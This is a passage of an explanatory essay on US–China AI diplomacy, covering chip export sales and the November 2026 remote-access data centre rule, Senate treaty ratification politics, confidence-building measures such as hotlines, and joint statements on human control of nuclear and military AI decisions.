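None of the published terms tied a sale to a commitment on AI safety. They did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, or the Chinese government to report accidents or limit training runs. Trump and Xi discussed AI "guardrails" at their meeting in May 2026, and Trump said that the H200 had also come up, but Tom's Hardware reports no link between the two topics. Nobody has tried giving China technology in exchange for restraint in AI, so the chip sales are not evidence that this approach fails.

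### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot buy, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The department wanted to ensure that its existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

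The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in the export rules. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The limit equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example of chip accounting, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. So a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train a small model without a licence, but not enough for a leading one at a single data centre or a group of linked ones.

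The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the records that operators must keep about who owns their customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

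It is uncertain whether the department has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The department also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government.

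The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will decide licence applications case by case. The rule's stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten the United States, and the published summaries mention no offer to approve more in exchange for safety tests. In principle, though, officials could approve more for companies that accept such tests and less for those that refuse.

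### Whether chips should be part of a bargain

Supporters of chip sales expect them to create goodwill or dependence. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Washington could then gain some influence over what they built by threatening to cut them off. But Beijing can see this too. According to Lutnick, it blocked purchases of the H200 to steer business to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% to almost nothing. Chinese leaders had already learned from American controls since 2022 that the supply could stop. As for goodwill, the H20 decision seems to have helped with magnets, but that was a trade of one product for another and involved no restraint in AI.

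Opponents of chip sales say that they strengthen a rival and gain nothing in return. These opponents include the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, who are sponsoring the Blackwell bill together. The missile case partly supports them, because China received benefits for several promises that its companies then broke. It is weaker evidence against a deal with real enforcement, because Washington kept forgiving violations and never had inspectors. However, chips are a more dangerous concession than satellite launches, because a buyer would use the computing power directly to catch up, whereas a rocket company learned from the launches as a side effect.

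A third group, which includes Singer, would keep chips out of safety talks. If both countries want to prevent an accident, neither should need a concession to cooperate, and a government that expects one has a reason to withhold cooperation until it gets it. Linking the subjects would also make the safety talks vulnerable to trade disputes. So far, Washington has not had to relax its chip controls to get small agreements. It tightened them in November 2026, two months after the countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the Shenzhen summit still went ahead that week.

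This seems the best policy for exchanging incident reports and safety tests, which require little sacrifice from China. It may not be enough to secure limits on training runs or chip numbers, which would require China to accept second place or give up its chance of overtaking. Beijing could reasonably expect more in return than a promise of further talks.

If Washington ever wanted to offer China computing power in exchange for restraint, renting it out would work better than exporting chips. The operator of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement, and can see how much computing power the customer is using, which would help with verification. Washington could make the offer through the licences required since November. But China would have to accept the kind of dependence it refused with the H200, and its laboratories would be training their best models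 on machines that a rival could turn off.

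## Winning consent in Washington

An American president who offered to rent chips to China, or let Chinese inspectors into a data centre, would also have to defend the decision at home. A third of the Senate can block some agreements.

### Treaties and the ways around them

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. The president signs the treaty and sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and may recommend it. The president can ratify the treaty only after the Senate approves it, and senators can attach conditions to their approval. None of these steps has a deadline, so a committee chair who dislikes a treaty can decline to act on it.

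Presidents have easier options than a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law but does not need that vote. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own powers, and others need ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. A political commitment, such as the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, is not legally binding, and a president can make one in a joint statement.

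| Form | Consent needed | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Usually by giving notice |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Usually by giving notice, though related laws remain |
| Executive agreement on the president's authority | None | Usually by giving notice |
| Political commitment | None | At any time |

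A 1961 law restricts these shortcuts by requiring a treaty or new legislation before the United States can promise to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue about whether a ceiling on AI training runs is a limit on armaments, since private companies carry out most large runs. But the president would probably need Congress anyway, because an agreement between governments doesn't by itself bind companies. Even Daley's modest rule on declaring training runs depends on a national law that makes companies keep records. Such a law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

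A treaty is much harder to make than a political commitment, but not much harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Congress can try to make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but nobody has tested that law in court. For a foreign government, the main advantage of a treaty is political, because some members of the opposing party have usually voted for it and would find it awkward to attack later.

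### The votes of 1963, 1999 and 2010

Presidents have often promised to spend more on weapons to win votes for limiting them. All but the last of the percentages in the next table come from a study of Senate votes, which the next part of this section explains. The last is a rounded count of the Republicans who voted.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | Main promise on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
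| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | 76% | Continued underground testing |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 7% | About $4.5 billion a year to maintain warheads without tests |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | About a third | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty only on four conditions, known as safeguards. The United States would continue an ambitious programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and get better at detecting Soviet tests. President Kennedy confirmed these promises in a letter to Senate leaders. Senator Henry Jackson, who later attacked SALT I, pressed for the safeguards and then voted for the treaty. The safeguards helped win over senators who feared that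 the country would become complacent, but they also help explain why the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

Bill Clinton made similar promises to win support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He would pay for computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check ageing warheads, keep the test site ready, and consider leaving the treaty if his officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. Opponents replied that other countries could hide small explosions, and that nobody knew whether the simulations would work. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that the programme of simulations and experiments was promising, but that they could not guarantee it would succeed.

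The timing also hurt Clinton. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to act on the treaty for two years. Democrats demanded a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within about two weeks. By then Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had helped gather more than enough votes to defeat the treaty. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, and Clinton asked for one too, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. The treaty fell 18 votes short of two-thirds. Even Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, voted against it.

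Barack Obama had more time. He submitted New START in May 2010, along with a promise of $80 billion for nuclear modernisation over a decade. He needed the votes of at least nine Republicans, and many Republicans had left the negotiating to Kyl, now their second-ranking senator. Administration officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. After the Republicans gained seats in the November elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, but Kyl still refused to support him. Obama left the offer in place and won the support of another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Obama also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds.

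Clinton and Obama both offered money, and both had the support of senior military officers. The clearest difference is that Obama had seven months to bargain and found respected Republicans to vouch for New START. His opponents also had a weaker technical case. New START kept familiar kinds of limits, while the test ban would have permanently ended nuclear testing, which many senators thought necessary to keep the arsenal reliable.

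### What doves pay for approval

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a more dovish president than Richard Nixon could also have gone to China, but would have had to make larger concessions at home. These concessions are usually extra military spending on things the agreement does not cover. Their argument qualifies the saying, often repeated, that only Nixon could go to China, which means that voters trust a well-known anti-communist to make peace with communists.

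Their model measures how good an outcome is for an American politician by

U = (1 − mD) + g × mD/(mD + mF)

Here mD is the share of American resources spent on the military and mF is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is what military strength wins abroad. Hawks have a higher g because they care more about the second part.

Suppose both countries spend 25% on their armed forces, and a treaty would cut both to 15%. The outcomes below use invented values of g, 0.6 for a dove and 1.2 for a hawk.

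| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.075 |
| Hawk | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

The dove prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because it saves money, while the hawk wants it only if the rival complies. In the model, the president knows whether the rival is honest, but most senators do not. Suppose the senator whose vote decides the matter is a hawk who sees a 25% chance that the rival is honest. If a hawkish president proposes the treaty, the senator can conclude that the rival is honest and vote for it. A dovish president would propose it whether or not the rival was honest, so the senator learns nothing from the proposal. The treaty is then worth 0.25 × 1.45 + 0.75 × 1.30, or about 1.34, to the senator, who votes against it because that is slightly less than the value of no treaty.

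A dovish president can get around this with the help of a senator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Suppose this specialist is also a hawk, and values denying the president a victory at 0.15. If the rival is honest, the specialist will endorse the treaty in return for a favour worth 0.05. If the rival is going to cheat, the favour has to be worth 0.20. Other senators can therefore trust the endorsement even if they know the president granted a favour for it, as long as the favour was small. A treaty with an honest rival is worth 0.10 to the president, so if the president loses 0.05 by granting the favour, the trade is worthwhile. But if partisan hostility raises the value of a presidential defeat from 0.15 to 0.30, the specialist will want a favour worth 0.20 even when the rival is honest, and the president does better to give up.

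Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements to see whether this happened in practice. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs wanted new submarines and bombers in return for supporting SALT I, and Nixon agreed. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said that the administration had promised what it was "determined to do anyway." The Senate, with 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, approved the Interim Agreement by 88 votes to two. Nixon had submitted it as an executive agreement, so the House also voted and passed it by 329 to seven.

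Carter had more trouble with SALT II in 1979. He had cancelled the B-1 bomber and promised to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons, so senators already thought him soft. Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat respected on defence, wanted the military budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% in real terms, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, partly because inflation was high, and announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on a vote. One historian of the debate thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

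The second comparison is between George W. Bush and Obama. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspection system of its own and relied on an older one, yet no senator voted against it. Obama's New START made broadly similar cuts and had new inspections, but 26 senators voted against it. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, said that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but that they doubted Obama had got the best deal available.

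The comparison covers only four agreements, and in both pairs the Democrat sought approval when relations with Moscow were worse. Senators may therefore have wanted more weapons because they distrusted Moscow rather than the president. Kreps and colleagues take account of this but cannot fully separate the two causes. In their list of all major treaties with Moscow since 1945, Democratic and Republican presidents did not differ significantly in how often they won ratification, although Republicans tended to win by larger margins. This fits the claim that doves make larger concessions rather than fail more often, but it would also fit a much smaller advantage for hawks.

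Extra spending may also cancel much of an agreement's restraint. Three senators warned Carter that building up weapons outside SALT II would violate its spirit. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might object to what a president offered senators to win their support for an AI agreement. If the offer were tighter chip controls, China could see the whole package as containment and withdraw. China would more easily accept extra money for laboratories that test AI models, but that might not satisfy a hawkish senator.

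### How the public reacts to conciliation

Public opinion also gives hawks an advantage. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports survey experiments in which participants read about an American president dealing with China. The president was either a hawk or a dove, and either kept to the existing policy or withdrew troops as a conciliatory gesture. Participants then said whether they approved.

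Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of both presidents, by about 35 percentage points for the dove but only 12 for the hawk, according to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*. Participants then learned how China had responded. If it took advantage of the United States, they punished both presidents, but the dove much more. If it cooperated, the hawk became more popular than before, while the dove still lost support. Participants were more confident that making peace was in the national interest when a hawk was doing it.

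A survey can isolate the effect of a president's reputation, which historical cases cannot do, but its participants hear only one side. A real president would face months of attacks from opponents and could campaign in response. Withdrawing troops is also a more visible concession than exchanging reports about AI accidents, so the penalty for a small AI agreement might be much lower.

Hawks may also use their advantage to hold out for better terms. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses a formal model to argue that a hawk can renegotiate more effectively after an election, because a hawk's threat to walk away is credible. Before the election, this can lead hawks to reject deals that would have benefited both countries. A rival may also find a hawk's overture harder to believe. When researchers asked Americans about a Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic, respondents generally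 thought the leader less sincere if he was a hawk than if he was a dove.

Few voters follow the details of an agreement. Just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. This inattention gives senators and lobbyists more influence than the level of public support suggests.

American views of China have also been less uniformly hostile than speeches in Congress. In spring 2025, 77% of Americans told Pew they had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81% a year earlier. That summer, 53% told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China rather than work to limit the growth of its power, up from 40% in 2024. These results are compatible, because people can dislike a government and still want to deal with it. Neither question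 was about AI, however, and support for cooperation in general is a poor guide to how people would react to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

### Laws that restrict contact with China

Congress can also stop cooperation before it begins by refusing to pay for it. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia concerned about espionage and human rights, added a restriction to a spending law. Known as the Wolf Amendment, it forbids NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically allows it. Congress has kept renewing it.

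The amendment allows NASA to work with China if it first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the contact will not give China sensitive technology or involve officials directly responsible for human rights abuses. NASA used this procedure to coordinate with China over observations of the Chang'e-4 landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019. It can also meet Chinese scientists at multilateral events. The law allows some cooperation but makes it slow and risky for officials.

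A dispute in 2011 showed how broadly Congress read the restriction. In May of that year, the White House science office took part in talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a spending law to control the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law, although it had spent only about $3,500 on the talks. The science office also helps to coordinate AI policy, so its staff would have to consider the restriction before planning a joint project with Beijing.

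Congress has separately limited military contacts. In 1999, after the Cox Report, it prohibited exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing them to certain advanced capabilities, nuclear operations or Pentagon laboratories, among other things. American and Chinese officers could probably still agree on how to report an AI accident, but inviting Chinese officers to test a safeguard in an American military laboratory would be much harder.

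Several bills of 2025 and 2026 would go further. In January 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced one to prohibit American companies and universities from working with Chinese organisations on AI research. It would also have covered safety research, including joint work on harmless problems that might build trust between engineers. Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

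In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. If such a bill became law, a president could no longer promise chips to Beijing without the risk that Congress would block the sale. The bill's supporters would see that as its purpose, because they fear a president might trade a lasting technological advantage for a temporary diplomatic success.

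Some hawkish bills could make an agreement easier to reach. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of confirming their location. Its sponsors want to prevent smuggling to China, but inspectors checking an AI agreement would need the same technology. A hawkish senator who had voted for the bill would find it hard to call that technology too intrusive in Chinese data centres, though the bill would not require it in American ones.

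### The Senate elected in 2026

Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democrats and their allies held 47, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the new Senate, which meets in January 2027, will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. The Democratic total includes two senators who caucus with the party, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

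If all 100 senators vote, a treaty will need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it, or at least 23 Democratic votes if every Republican does. Either party can therefore block a treaty alone if 34 of its members vote against it.

| Decision, if all members vote | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 11 |
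| End debate on most laws | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto, with two-thirds of the House | 67 | 11 |

Democrats also won the House, and National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) projected that they would hold more than 250 of its 435 seats. They can investigate what Trump offers China and put restrictions in spending bills. But he can veto those bills, and overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if every member votes.

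Trump will face almost the same division in the Senate as Nixon did in 1972, but Nixon's era had many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. Today's parties are further apart, and in the model this means a president must offer more to win an endorsement. A Republican president may still find a treaty easier to pass than a Democrat would, because Republican senators have less reason to deny their own president a success. This advantage is smaller if they think he wants a deal with Beijing so badly that he would accept a poor one, since he would then have the same credibility problem as a dove.

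### Whether political change helps or hurts

Foreign governments have to consider who will be president next. Changes of leadership can also help negotiators, according to *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's book on arms control between rivals. Its evidence includes a statistical analysis, a long case study of the INF Treaty and three shorter cases.

Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest make rivals less certain about each other, and that this uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that used to rely on informal understandings may want a formal agreement, with light monitoring, to protect themselves in case the other side's behaviour changes. States that used to expect deception may see a chance that the other side has changed and risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

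The trust thresholds from the assurance game show why the second kind of agreement needs inspectors. In that example, a government needed 67% confidence in its rival to show restraint, or 50% if inspectors could give early warning of cheating. A government with only 20% confidence would refuse an agreement even with inspections. If a new leader took power in the rival state and confidence rose to 55%, the government would accept an agreement, but only with inspections. The INF Treaty fits this pattern well. Gorbachev's arrival gave Washington some reason to think Soviet policy had changed, and the two governments agreed to far more intrusive inspections than before.

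The opposite view is that political change makes American promises worthless. On this view, Beijing has no reason to make a painful concession to one president if the next can cancel what it received in return. The history of the Iran nuclear agreement supports both views. Hassan Rouhani's election as president in 2013 helped open the way to the agreement, which included extensive inspections. Trump's election in 2016 then led to the American withdrawal.

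If the next president might withdraw from an agreement, whether it is still worthwhile for the other country depends on when that country has to make its concessions. Suppose China would receive a benefit of 10 a year for as long as the United States kept an agreement. The current president will keep it for the two years left in office, and there is a 50% chance that the next will leave at once instead of keeping it for a four-year term. China's expected benefit is then 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A permanent concession at the start that China values at 25 would be worthwhile unless the chance of an American withdrawal were above 87.5%, but one it values at 45 would not be. If China instead made yearly concessions that it values at 6, and could stop whenever the United States did, it would have a net benefit of 4 in every year the agreement lasted, whoever won the election.

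Volatility does the most damage to agreements that require large, irreversible concessions early. Disclosing a list of secret data centres is such a concession, because the other side keeps the information even if it leaves the agreement. Regular incident reports give up information more gradually, and a country can stop sending them if the other side leaves.

Vaynman's theory explains when agreements begin better than how long they last. Leaders change much more often than rivals sign arms control agreements, so a new leader can only be part of the explanation. Rivals also need something to gain from restraint, and some changes make them more suspicious. Vaynman made an earlier version of the argument in a 2014 dissertation, before the American withdrawals from the Iran agreement and the INF Treaty. Those withdrawals do not refute it, but they have given other governments more reason to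 see an American election as a danger as well as an opportunity.

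## Agreements that ask for smaller concessions

A government that fears what the next American president might do can limit itself to agreements it would not mind losing. Many of these are confidence-building measures, steps such as a hotline or advance notice that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. They need little inspection, because each side can see whether the other answers its messages. The leading state keeps its lead and its technology. Going first also carries little risk, since a state that sets up a hotline and gets no reply has lost little more than the equipment. A president can usually agree to such a measure without the Senate's approval.

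The same features limit what these agreements can do. An agreement that lets both sides keep all their weapons doesn't slow the race between them. Without inspectors, neither side can find the other's secret programmes. A president doesn't need Congress to drop a promise made without its approval. Better communication doesn't help when two governments already understand each other and want different things.

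### The hotline and the rules for warships

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. He later had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster. In June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum on a direct link. The link was a teleprinter line by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side promised only to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

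American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer.

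A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to talk. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks or shine searchlights at the other side's bridge. Naval officers would meet every year to review complaints. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between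 ships, but the Americans refused because fixed distances would have made surveillance harder.

American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983, when relations were very bad. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the fall, but they do not explain why the number was still low in 1983. The agreement did not settle what each navy was entitled to do. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had a right to be there.

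The United States has had a similar problem with China. The two countries have held talks on maritime safety since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but Chinese ships and aircraft still make dangerous approaches. Some Chinese strategists compare such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. They want American patrols to leave the waters near China, and rules that make the patrols safer also make them easier to continue.

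### Osgood's small steps and the withdrawals of 1991

In a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without negotiating first. One side would announce a small conciliatory step, say that it was part of a longer plan, invite the other side to match it, and then carry it out whether or not the other side had agreed. The step had to be easy to observe and too small to weaken the first side's defenses. If the other side matched it, the next step could be larger. If the other side took advantage, the first side would respond firmly but in proportion, then try again.

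An example with invented numbers shows why the steps should be small. Suppose a state would lose 10 points by making one large concession and gain 40 if its rival matched it. The state gains 30 overall with a match and loses 10 without one, so it must believe the chance of a match is at least 25%. If the concession is divided into ten equal steps, the state loses 1 point on each step and gains 4 if the step is matched. A state that stops after one unmatched step risks only 1 point for the same possible gain of 30, so a chance of about 3% is enough. If it continues for three unmatched steps, as Osgood's advice to be patient suggests, it risks 3 points and needs a chance of about 9%.

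The example assumes that a rival who matches the first step will match them all, but a clever one could match the early steps that require little sacrifice and stop before one that requires a lot. A state must also be able to divide its concession into equal parts, which the Americans could not do with their atomic monopoly in 1946.

Supporters of Osgood's idea often point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet Union stopped jamming some Western broadcasts, and the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. But the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both governments, and they were already negotiating. Gorbachev tried something similar in August 1985 by stopping all Soviet nuclear tests. The United States went on testing, and the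 Soviet Union resumed its own tests after 18 months.

Smaller concessions had their best result in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried about who controlled thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, many of them outside Russia. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

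| | What each side gave up | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Almost nothing | Regular test messages |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Some freedom to harass ships | Its own crews, annual meetings |
| Withdrawals, 1991 | Thousands of tactical nuclear weapons | Its own intelligence |

The United States finished its withdrawals by the middle of 1992, and by then the Soviet weapons in the other republics had been moved to Russia. A treaty would probably have taken years, and speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush's speech.

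Bush's first step was unusually easy. The American navy was glad to be rid of weapons that were a nuisance to guard, and the short-range missiles had lost most of their purpose when Soviet forces began leaving Eastern Europe. The United States would have lost little if Gorbachev had done nothing. The pledges also provided for no inspections and no agreed count of the weapons, which no treaty has ever limited. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so nobody abroad can say how many Russia destroyed. American officials said in 2004 that Russia had mostly kept its promises, but later accused it of breaking some of them.

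### The statement on nuclear decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States unilaterally promised to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It then tried to get China to make a similar promise. Newspapers predicted an agreement before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but the two sides neither reached one nor set up formal talks on the subject.

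Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that the American promise may have made a joint promise less attractive to Beijing, because Washington would have given up nothing new and people tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it. Other countries hesitated too. The United States removed a similar clause from its declaration on military AI because, a State Department official explained, it might have stopped other countries from signing.

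American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to TechCentral, the State Department was then pressing both China and Russia to match the American promise. In September, China declined to sign a declaration in Seoul that included such a promise. GZERO Media (2024) reported that the White House had already disclosed a Chinese refusal.

Meanwhile, specialists had been meeting unofficially. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The participants found that they used key terms differently, so they wrote a shared glossary. They also found that they agreed on human control of nuclear launches. Colin Kahl, who led the American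 side, said with pride that the two presidents had endorsed this principle. The dialogue may have helped, but its members are inclined to believe it did, and American diplomats had been officially asking for the same thing.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House (2024) said they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn. In a briefing published by the White House (2024), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called the nuclear statement the first of its kind by the two countries. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but argued that "you need to start somewhere". He would not explain why China had changed its position.

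The wording may be part of the explanation, because it was narrower than the texts that Beijing did not support.

| Text | What humans must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul declaration, September 2024 | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Signed | Did not sign |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Against | Abstained |

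Under the Lima statement, a president must decide whether to launch, but an AI system could still detect a supposed attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. If the system were wrong and the president had only ten minutes to decide, human control might do little to prevent a mistaken launch. RSIS, a think tank in Singapore, warns that such systems have little real data to learn from, that an enemy could tamper with the data, and that people under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too much. The statement also does not define human control or provide any way to check it. Checking would require examining the software and procedures of a country's nuclear command, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

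Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. A year later, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies on it. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for these systems. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first.

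Trump and Xi then discussed human control at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether a single drone strike would count as major. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding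 will work.

### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

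The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares support for the three nonbinding declarations.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 40 by late February | No | No |

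The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsements, including those of nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. The declaration left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the lower support partly to the summits' loss of momentum after a delay and to tension between the United States and Europe. According to Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

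American policy had changed between the second summit and the third. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI that only called for more discussion. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. A government can therefore reject a text that requires almost nothing of it if officials fear what will come next.

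### The talks on autonomous weapons

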